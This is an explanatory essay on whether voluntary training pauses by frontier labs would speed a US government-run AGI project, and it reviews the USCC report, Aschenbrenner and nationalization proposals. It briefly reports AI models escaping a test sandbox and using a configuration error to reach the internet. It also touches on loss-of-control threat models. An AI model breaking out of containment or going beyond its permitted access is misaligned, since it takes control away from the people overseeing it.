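# Would a private AI pause hasten calls for a government-run AGI project?

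## What counts as a private pause, and what counts as a government-run project?

A private AI pause is a company's own decision to stop some of its work on more capable AI models, without a law or government order requiring it. A government-run AGI project is a programme in which the state sets the goals and controls the work of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive work. In the United States, private companies lead that work. Those with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. The worry is that a lab that stopped out of caution might prompt the US government to take over the work.

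Suppose a leading lab announces that it has stopped training stronger models because it does not yet know how to make them safe. Officials could let its rivals continue or regulate the whole industry. They could also decide that the country's position in AI cannot depend on one company's safety concerns, and that the state must build AGI or direct the people who do.

No full private pause has happened yet, but there has been a partial one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could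 build AI safely.

### Kinds of pause

A lab can pause work on a model at any of several stages before release. Pretraining comes early, costs the most and gives a model its basic abilities. Anthropic moved this stage from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites a note in the essay in which Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time. OpenAI paused at a later stage in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, and stopped running its frontier models internally.

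A lab can also finish a model and hold it back. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Or a lab can restrict how its own staff use a finished model. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable, under a rule Lotz described in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

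A government that wants the capability has reason to demand access to a model that has been trained but not released, whereas if training stops, someone has to build the model first. A training halt is therefore the better argument for a state project, while a release halt is a better argument for a contract or an order giving the government access. News reports tend to blur the two. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* led with the hold on general release, while most outlets led with the training delay. Both accounts were accurate, although Anthropic had still released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

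Private pauses also differ in who stops. In a unilateral pause one lab stops while its rivals continue, and in a coordinated pause several or all of the leading labs stop or slow together. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which fell well short of an agreement to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes further and favours a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think that could take decades. Governments would have to monitor and enforce a Halt, so it is not a private pause.

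The private pauses of 2026 ran from days to months. OpenAI's September stop lasted 11 days. Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied by January. No government could fund and staff a frontier laboratory in that time, so a pause of this length can influence a state project only by changing what officials expect the labs to do next. An open-ended stop would differ because officials could not wait it out.

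Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a pause is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and this is some evidence against the most cynical reading. But the doubt may not matter much politically, because officials react to the announcement, and a pause that changes little inside the company could still alarm them.

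### From customer to owner

State involvement in AI ranges from buying a product to running the laboratory. The examples below come mostly from other industries, and two rely on a secondary account, Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*.

| What the state does | Example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Buys services | US agencies hire the software company Palantir | Its own use of the product |
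| Funds companies | In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent for about $2 billion in incentives to quantum companies | The conditions on the money |
| Takes an equity stake | OpenAI reportedly suggested giving the federal government 5 percent of the company | A share of the gains, and votes if the shares carry them |
| Issues compulsory orders | Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, the president can put a defence order ahead of a supplier's other customers | Particular deliveries |
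| Directs a consortium of contractors | In the Manhattan Project the Army set the goal and firms such as DuPont built and ran plants | Goals and schedule |
| Owns the company | In 1976 a government-created company, Conrail, took over bankrupt railways | The whole business |
| Runs its own laboratory | The Naval Research Laboratory employs its scientists as federal staff | Everything, hiring included |

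The order is only rough, because the same instrument, such as equity, can give the state a great deal of control or almost none. OpenAI's version would have shared out money through a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays oil money to residents. The 5 percent stake going into the fund would have been worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on the companies' boards, which it would use to block decisions that could harm citizens. This might let it decide whether a lab trains its next model.

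A project is government-run when the government controls its goals and work, which can happen well before the government owns it. A consortium of private contractors qualifies if officials decide what it builds. A grant that helps a lab pursue its own plans faster doesn't make the lab's project government-run. It is a form of state-funded racing, in which the government gives private labs public money, contracts or priority access so that they reach AGI before a rival country. Barnett and Scher use "US National Project" for something more ambitious than either, in which the government races to develop advanced AI and also tries to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide.

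Many of the likely outcomes fall in the middle of the table, under soft nationalization, in which the state gains control over labs through contracts, orders, stakes or security rules without owning them outright. The reasons to expect this are mostly practical. A buyout would be very expensive (investors valued Anthropic alone at around $1.3 trillion shortly after its November listing), and Google's AI work is hard to separate from the rest of Google. Officials also tend to credit private competition for the American lead and would hesitate to end it. Without a buyout, they can still require security clearances, place a representative on a board, insist on approving large training runs or decide who gets scarce computing power. Each step looks modest, but together they could take away a lab's final say over what it builds while leaving its shareholders in place. Something similar happened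 in 2008, when the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives while their shares kept trading.

These obstacles may matter less to a government convinced that superintelligence would settle the balance of power. It might well find the money and the legal authority for full nationalization, or for something indistinguishable from it. Most governments would still use intermediate powers before going that far, and a lab that paused would probably face those powers first.

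A second objection is that the term is too broad. Inspections and incident reports are ordinary regulation, and many industries live with them. A government-run project needs the power to order a lab to build something, and the power to order it to stop is not enough. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would give the state considerable power over the labs without creating a project. But a lab that has paused is exactly the kind of company that officials might want to order to build.

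### Calls, a project, and a project without the cautious labs

The question tends to merge three outcomes that need different evidence.

Louder calls for a state project are the easiest outcome to produce, and they can happen without a pause. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024. In March 2026, before any of that year's training halts, Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he considered this unlikely on the current course. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* pairs his remark with a warning from Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, that an industry which took white-collar jobs and rejected the military would bring nationalization on itself. Karp's warning should not be counted as a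 call for nationalization.

The motive behind a call for nationalization also matters. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published a month before Anthropic's announcement, objects to a weapon of mass destruction being in the hands of "oligarchs". Someone with that objection might welcome a pause, while someone who wants the state to step in because the labs have become too timid would be angry about one. A count of articles in favour of nationalization would include both without distinguishing them.

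For a government-run project to exist, someone with authority must set a goal, find money, and give officials power over the work. Advisory reports and opinion pieces do none of this. Evidence of a project would be an appropriation, an order, a contract with goals the government wrote, or a new agency with staff and computers.

People who favour caution worry most about a project that bypasses cautious developers, meaning labs willing to delay or stop for safety reasons even when this puts them at a disadvantage. A government project would not necessarily do this. The US government might recruit the paused lab, whose engineers would still be among the best available, or compel it to take part, or it might instead give the work to less hesitant rivals. It could also bypass the cautious lab without a state project, by funding those rivals. So even solid proof that a pause leads to a project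 would not show who would run it or how carefully.

### What "hasten" compares

To hasten a government-run project is to bring forward something that might happen anyway, so the effect of a pause is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government-run project has a 20 percent chance of starting by 2030 if no lab pauses and a 25 percent chance if one does. The pause then accounts for only five of the 25 percentage points, since the other 20 would be there without it.

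Pressure for a government-run AGI project may exist even without a private pause. In July 2026, before either OpenAI or Anthropic had announced a halt to training, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *AI wars* argued that if the labs' bets paid off, the US government might insist on monopolizing the results for safety and geopolitical reasons. Barnett and Scher likewise expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, with or without a pause. If governments step in because AI is succeeding, a pause that slowed progress could postpone a government-run project rather than hasten it.

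The events of 2026 are hard to interpret because the pauses and alarming incidents came together. OpenAI slowed its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. If demands for state control rose afterwards, the escapes might explain the rise just as well as the pauses do. Anthropic's November delay is a somewhat clearer case because Amodei says that no incident prompted it, but it came during the same period of anxiety.

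This question draws on an older argument about replaceability, which holds that if one lab gives up work, another will soon do it. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, so a lab that stops may change who builds a dangerous system but not whether it gets built. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used illustrative figures of an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60 percent if a rival does. If a rival is certain to take over the work, stopping lowers the odds from 80 to 60. If nobody takes it over, and nothing else goes wrong, stopping raises them to 100. On those figures, stopping improves the odds only if the chance of replacement is below one half. An agreement among all the labs would leave no rival company to take over, but the worry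 about state action is that the government could do so instead, and the work would continue even if every company paused.

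## What did the US-China commission recommend in 2024, and what has Washington done since?

The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme. Of the report's 32 recommendations, this one is listed first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but their vote also covered its chapters on Taiwan and unsafe consumer goods, so it is weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

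The commission has an audience for its advice. Congress set it up around the time of the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that its job was to watch both China and the executive branch. A Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing, and the commissioners talk regularly with administration officials.

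### What the commissioners asked for

Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest US defence priority.

Multiyear contracts matter because Congress mostly funds agencies one year at a time, and a data centre takes longer than that to pay for itself. A company with a five-year government order can borrow against it. The DX rating would move AI projects to the front of the queue for scarce parts such as electrical transformers. The commissioners didn't define the "ecosystem", so the rating might cover power and cooling equipment as well as chips.

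They named no government laboratory to do the work and no agency to lead it, and they gave no budget or safety conditions. The ten key recommendations mention national laboratories elsewhere, but as partners in enforcing export controls. In an interview with Kuiken and the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Kuiken said that the programme would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

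This is much less than the name suggests. The Army directed the Manhattan Project, but here Congress would set the goal, and nobody had decided who would control the work. The contracts could leave the research to the labs, which would be state-funded racing, or require government approval of each training run, which would suggest a government-run project. The recommendation's wording is also ambiguous. "Acquiring" AGI implies that the government ends up holding something, but a private company ahead of its Chinese competitors could meet the stated aim of "U.S. AGI leadership."

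The commission's definition of AGI is also contradictory, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The commissioners described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as good as a typical chemist at chemistry and a typical lawyer at law might meet the first half of that definition, but it would fail the second, which is closer to what many people call superintelligence. This matters because a contractor has to know what it has promised to deliver, and a system that meets the first half could arrive years before one that meets the second.

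The recommendation does not depend on a lab stopping. The chapter behind it, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), treats American AI companies as a national advantage, and its discussion of AI does not mention that one of them might refuse to continue. Some of the demand for a state-backed race therefore existed about two years before the training halts of 2026, which cannot have caused it. But the plan assumes willing contractors, so if the leading lab turned down the contract, officials would have to pay its rivals instead or go beyond what the commission proposed.

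### The argument for racing

The commissioners argued that whichever country leads in certain technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor, particularly where the first mover keeps an advantage. They expected AI to bring both economic and military gains, citing a McKinsey estimate that the economic gains could reach $4.4 trillion a year worldwide. An army with better AI could process satellite images and intercepted signals faster, find enemy forces sooner and coordinate drones, which might be decisive in a war over Taiwan.

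They also thought the American lead was real but insecure. At the time, Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Estimates of the gap in AI models were smaller. Industry insiders put it at a year or more and Alibaba's chairman at two years or more, but by June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4. Export controls were slowing China down, but Chinese companies could get around them by renting restricted chips through cloud services abroad.

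All of this supports spending money to stay ahead in AI. Justifying a crash programme for AGI would also require showing that AGI is achievable soon, that public money would bring it noticeably closer, and that the country that got it first would keep the benefit. The chapter covers chips, data, cloud computing and weapons at length but does not make that argument. The recommendation mentions AGI, but the chapter does not discuss it after that. Lovely found the same pattern in the report as a whole.

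In interviews, commissioners gave further reasons for the recommendation. Jacob Helberg, who was then also advising the chief executive of the government contractor Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this extremely seriously. He said the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Kuiken was less specific, telling Axios that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that the United States needed to be the "first mover". The idea was already circulating in Washington, since Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a government AGI project five months before the report came out.

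The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for the first-mover argument. Seth, a reader who debated Lovely's article with him online, noted that the United States won the race for nuclear weapons but the Soviet Union had them soon afterwards, partly by stealing American work. A lead in AGI might last longer if AI systems could speed up AI research. It might also be shorter, because a model is a file, and stealing a file is easier than building a uranium plant. The commissioners did not address either possibility, although the value of winning a race depends heavily on how long the winner stays ahead.

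### Is there a Chinese state AGI programme?

Lovely's main criticism was that nothing in the report supported Helberg's statement about China. He compared the statement with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens, but by then the claim had helped justify a large military build-up.

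He got one detail wrong when he said the report had 344 endnotes, since the technology chapter alone has more than 550. The commissioners had plenty of evidence, but most of it concerned a different claim, that the Chinese state is investing heavily in AI and the industries it depends on. State-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion before a new chip fund raised another $47.5 billion. The government had also put about $6.2 billion into building data centres in the west of the country, where land and power are cheap, and more than $28 billion had come from other sources.

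The same chapter describes rather scattered efforts to build models. Some 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that there were too many models and that they were wasting computing power. Regulators required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were politically "safe", along with thousands more that the model should decline to answer. Dozens of companies duplicating each other's work while preparing for censorship tests do not look much like a crash programme, though a government could want both AGI and obedient chatbots. The chapter comes closest to Helberg's claim in its finding that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models.

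The commission described two concentrated Chinese state programmes, but no comparable research centre or budget for AGI. One was Project 596, the national effort that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. The other was in quantum technology, where the state had gathered much of its research in Hefei. One laboratory there reportedly received $1.06 billion in 2017, and Baidu and Alibaba had meanwhile closed their own quantum laboratories.

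The expert testimony doesn't appear to have focused on AGI either. Helberg co-chaired the commission's February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, where a witness from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) testified. CSET's testimony, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, covered investment trends, the institutions behind China's commercial AI development, how China governs AI, and what was holding the industry back.

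Lovely went further and argued that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese AGI race was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one. This is too strong, because the commissioners also received classified briefings and put some of what they learned into a classified annex. Helberg may have known something he could not publish. Still, governments that want to warn the public about a secret programme can usually state a conclusion without revealing how they reached it, and the commissioners published no such conclusion.

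Seth agreed with Lovely that China had probably not been racing for AGI, but thought Lovely's evidence was poor. Lovely had relied partly on a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build a domestic industry worth 1 trillion renminbi. Lovely read this as ordinary industrial ambition, since the target was close to later market forecasts. Seth rightly replied that a public document from 2017 reveals almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately want now, given how much everyone has learned about AI since. He also thought Lovely's list of the commission's technical errors, such as its references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", was beside the point, because the commission could get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. That seems fair about the importance of AGI, but the errors are more damaging on the question of whether anyone with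 technical knowledge checked the top recommendation before it went to Congress.

Helberg's side could have cited better evidence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, and Beijing's city government published measures to promote it the following month. But the term also means "general-purpose AI", so Chinese officials may have meant either a machine that can do everything a person can or a domestic ChatGPT.

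Later evidence makes the picture clearer but doesn't settle it. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model startled American observers in January 2025, says it is trying to build AGI, but its money came from a hedge fund, not the state. The headline targets in the State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan were for adoption, with AI agents and devices to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The commission now describes a contest over adoption too. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, argues that China's open models and its factories strengthen each other. Cheap models that anyone can download and run on modest hardware spread through industry, and their use there produces data that competitors cannot get. The paper warns that even successful controls on the computing power used for training may not prevent this.

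Releasing models openly also doesn't fit well with a secret race, since a government that expected the first AGI to decide the balance of power would presumably want to keep its best models in the country. But Beijing might change its mind quickly, and it has more ways to pressure private companies than Washington does, which is probably what the commissioners meant by "ostensibly private". The public evidence therefore suggests that China has a heavily subsidized AI industry, that some of its companies want to build AGI, and that the government could take control of them at short notice, but not that the government is already running a programme to build AGI first. Signs of such a programme would include an order merging leading labs, computing power reserved for a single project, or a sudden end to open releases by companies that had relied on them.

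An American programme might also help to create the rival it was meant to beat. Seth thought that China was deciding whether to race at about that time, and that its view of American intentions would strongly influence the decision. China Daily (2024), an official Chinese newspaper, quoted a commentator who took the Manhattan Project proposal as a sign that Americans now regarded almost all Chinese technology as a security threat. One newspaper's reaction is little evidence of what Chinese leaders thought. Still, the claim that China was racing, which was premature in 2024, could plausibly become true partly because Americans acted on it.

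### What Washington has built since

The commission turned to other subjects in 2025. Its hearing topics included space, energy and supply chains, according to USCC's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025). One of its 28 recommendations that year was to bring export controls and sanctions under a single agency, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* explains. The big technology initiative it proposed was for quantum. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commissioners' view that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy. The March 2026 working paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, but in a guide to key terms, which makes no recommendations to Congress.

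Congress took some small steps in 2025. The budget law that President Trump signed in July gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and start work on models for science and engineering. The annual defence law signed in December required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including systems that might approach AGI. The subjects it must study include adversaries' progress, which Helberg had treated as a settled question a year earlier.

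The Pentagon came closer to Kuiken's "contract vehicles" in July 2025, when it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security tasks. These were the right companies, but the Pentagon was paying for uses of their technology, not for a race to AGI. Even if it spent all $800 million, the labs would still depend on private investors to fund nearly everything they build.

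The Genesis Mission sounds most like what the commission wanted. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Energy Department must connect its supercomputers, scientific datasets and laboratories in one platform, and use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

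Genesis is government-run, which the commission's programme might never have been. The energy secretary is in charge, and federal laboratories do much of the work. But its purpose is to speed up science, and the order does not mention AGI. The order also provided no new money, because a president cannot appropriate funds, so it depends on what Congress provides. Private companies are still involved. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

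The commission proposed AGI as the goal, with private companies doing the work, while Genesis has the state directing the work towards a different goal. A future administration could try to combine the AGI goal with state direction. It would already have a platform, secure sites and agreements with the main labs, and it would need only another executive order to change Genesis's stated purpose. Getting enough chips and researchers to compete with a frontier lab would be far harder.

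Washington has also started buying shares in companies, which the commission did not mention in its recommendation. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel, the struggling American chip maker, for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded the company. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The stake OpenAI reportedly suggested would be a larger step because it would involve a frontier lab.

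Stakes like these do not let officials tell a company what to build, but they may make later intervention easier, because each one weakens the assumption that Washington does not own parts of technology companies. They also give the government a modest financial interest in continued AI spending. An official who wanted a lab to resume training could cite that interest, though it would hardly be decisive.

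By December 2026, the government has therefore put some of the commission's methods in place without adopting its goal of acquiring AGI. It has contracts with the leading labs, runs an AI platform for science and regularly takes equity stakes in companies. None of these measures commits the country to acquiring AGI, gives AI projects a DX rating or offers the labs enough multiyear funding to change their plans. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, for which he named a head in October 2026, adds an office whose name suggests that goal. If a lab paused now, there would be no national AGI programme for it to leave, and officials who wanted to replace its work would have to build one from measures designed for other purposes.

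## Why do some people want the state to build or own AGI?

The US-China commission gave Congress very little argument for a state-backed AGI programme. Other people have argued for state control at greater length, for different reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks private companies cannot keep their models from Chinese spies. Others want to end the race between American labs, or object to a handful of executives owning the technology. They expect events such as an espionage scandal or a stock-market crash to lead the government to intervene, and a voluntary pause plays little part in their accounts. A pause would therefore affect their case indirectly, by making some of their premises look more plausible and others less.

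### Keeping the models from China

Aschenbrenner published his argument in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. By his account, which appears in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, and the company regarded this as a leak. He makes the case for state involvement in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his 165-page essay on the future of AI. Its core runs roughly as follows:

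1. AI systems much smarter than people will be the most powerful weapons in the world, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
2. China will therefore make stealing American models a top priority.
3. A private company probably cannot stop a state that tries this hard.
4. The US government could, using its intelligence agencies and imposing restrictions that companies would not impose on themselves.
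5. So the government will have to take charge of building these systems.

Spies would try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. To protect them, Aschenbrenner proposes vetting researchers thoroughly, monitoring them constantly, making them work in secure rooms built for classified material and limiting their freedom to leave. The government would also guard the data centres. He thinks the need for this security alone justifies a state project.

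The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is weaker than that. The government could guard the buildings and vet the staff while a company kept deciding what to train, much as aircraft makers follow Pentagon rules on military secrets but still run their own businesses. Aschenbrenner needs his other arguments to get from protecting the labs to controlling them.

One of these is about who would control superintelligence. He thinks a chief executive who had it could plausibly overthrow the government, and that the country should no more allow a chief executive that power than let Elon Musk command its nuclear arsenal. He trusts courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders because they have restrained governments for centuries. He says the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test, presumably meaning OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November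 2023 and took him back within days.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety bears more directly on pauses. He imagines a year in which AI improves every week and safety tests give ambiguous results. Someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months, but intelligence reports then suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions and startups under commercial pressure would make them badly. He wants a government chain of command to make them, although he admits he isn't confident it would be competent.

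He would like the United States to use part of its lead to slow down and solve safety problems, but the labs would have to coordinate to do that. Amodei announced a decision of this kind in November, but his company made it alone.

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, followed by some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence by 2030. Officials might be convinced by a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking critical systems by itself. He also thought it fairly likely that discovering Chinese infiltration at the labs would be a major part of the trigger.

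His model for the change was the Covid pandemic, when American officials went from dismissing the threat to shutting down the country within weeks. His other precedent, the atomic bomb project, moved much more slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, and the government set up a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. An alarm about AI could likewise produce little more than a committee for two years.

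By December 2026, the alarm Aschenbrenner predicted has arrived roughly when he expected. In June the Atlantic Council, which published *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026), described models like Anthropic's Mythos as fundamentally changing global security, and OpenAI's models have since escaped their test environments. But the Atlantic Council's commission responded by asking for a new form of partnership between government and industry. "The Project", the government-run effort he envisioned, does not exist yet, though his forecast gives it until 2028.

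The forecast of AGI by 2027, on which the rest of the timetable depends, had critics from the start. Kannegieter (2024) wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security* that it relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, which gave him a financial reason to persuade people that AGI was near, though a government takeover of the labs might not have been good for his investors.

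In the takeover he foresees, the labs might "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He compares the relationship to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the Senate would ideally confirm the key officials. Once the danger had passed, companies would return to civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. The project would still be government-run, even if the labs kept their shareholders.

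Congress would also have to appropriate trillions of dollars. Barnett and Scher put peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at about half a percent of GDP each, which today would be a little over $150 billion. Aschenbrenner's version would be far larger than either.

### One project instead of a race

The main safety argument for centralizing AI development is that it would end competition between American labs. A lab that slows down for safety may lose its place to a rival. If all frontier work in the United States happened inside one project, no other American lab could overtake it, so the project could take more time over safety.

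A single national project might be able to pause for longer than a private lab acting alone. Suppose the leading lab is roughly two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab, which fits the ranges Amodei has given. The lab could stop for about two months before it lost first place, while a national project could stop for about nine before a Chinese lab caught up. The extra seven months would disappear if China stole the model, so the safety argument depends partly on Aschenbrenner's security measures. It also depends on the project choosing to use the time for safety, and officials who had justified the project as a race might prefer to keep the whole lead.

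An older proposal from online discussions of AI risk would have the government ban private companies from working with sufficiently large models, set up an agency to build safe AGI, and hire the researchers who lost their jobs because of the ban. The agency would run its own research, since the aim was to get everyone on the same team. One reply was that this might worsen competition between countries more than it eased competition between companies. The proposer hoped the agency could present itself as a project for all humanity. The reply was that the US government mostly talks about staying ahead of China.

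Barnett and Scher list several benefits of a national project. It could apply safeguards centrally, and dangerous capabilities would spread less easily. Bringing in other developers might lengthen the project's lead and give it more time. If the government later wanted to stop, it would have fewer developers to deal with and could redirect the project to design the technology needed to enforce a halt. They mention the first part of the Defense Production Act, which covers priority orders, as a possible legal route for bringing companies in.

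They still reject the idea as too dangerous. They rate a national project high for three of their four main risks (loss of control over AI, war and a lasting bad regime) and low only for the fourth, misuse by people such as terrorists. They rate today's arrangement, in which the government mostly leaves companies alone, high for loss of control and misuse but medium for war and a bad regime. By their ratings, a national project would therefore reduce the risk of misuse, increase the risks of war and a bad regime, and leave loss of control in the same category. They favour a worldwide halt, so their dislike of a race isn't surprising. But one would also expect them to welcome any real gain in safety, which makes their rejection more telling.

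They expect government involvement to grow in stages, as officials realize that human-level AI is possible. It might start with export controls, help on security and money for computing infrastructure, some of which had already begun when they wrote in May 2025. A full national project might follow, or a weaker version less focused on military dominance.

### Public ownership

The case for public ownership has less to do with China. In an August 2026 Guardian article, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two labs if investors give up on them.

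Schneier and Sanders want the state to take over the AI companies if they fail. They argue that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Prices stay low because the leading models perform much alike, and because open and Chinese competitors only a few months behind give theirs away. Investors may therefore decide that the labs will never earn a good enough return, and the companies would then collapse. The public would lose something valuable, because the companies have talented researchers and a great many people use their products.

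They would then split each company in two. The part that develops products would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing part would work like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs, and that Congress manages a research portfolio of about $200 billion. Executives and investors would get no generous exit payout, and researchers would be paid like civil servants.

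Schneier and Sanders propose nationalization without an AGI project. They call the goal of replacing humans with AGI "fanciful" and "anti-social", and they would limit training according to its cost and its benefit to the public. Aschenbrenner wants the state to reach superintelligence before China does, whereas Schneier and Sanders want the state to stop the two labs from pursuing it.

Pay is the weakest part of the plan. Much of the labs' value lies in their researchers, but Schneier and Sanders say that those who object to civil-service pay can leave. They expect that a crash might leave few private labs able to offer more. However, Google has other profitable businesses and could keep hiring even if OpenAI and Anthropic failed. A crash also looks distant, given Anthropic's valuation after its November listing.

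Spencer Ackerman wants the AI companies nationalized without waiting for a crash. He called for nationalization in an October column, but many readers thought he wanted to rescue the owners, so he reprinted it on 2 November with a new introduction in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). One of those readers had told him about the large payments France made to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman wants the owners to get nothing, or $20 and bus fare, as his subtitle puts it.

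One advocate of nationalization argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction, and that the few people who control it are untrustworthy and answer to nobody. He sees this as a fight over sovereignty that the public has to win, so he wants the government to take the companies without compensation. He suggests using the Defense Production Act to do it. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, so taking the companies without compensation would probably not survive in court.

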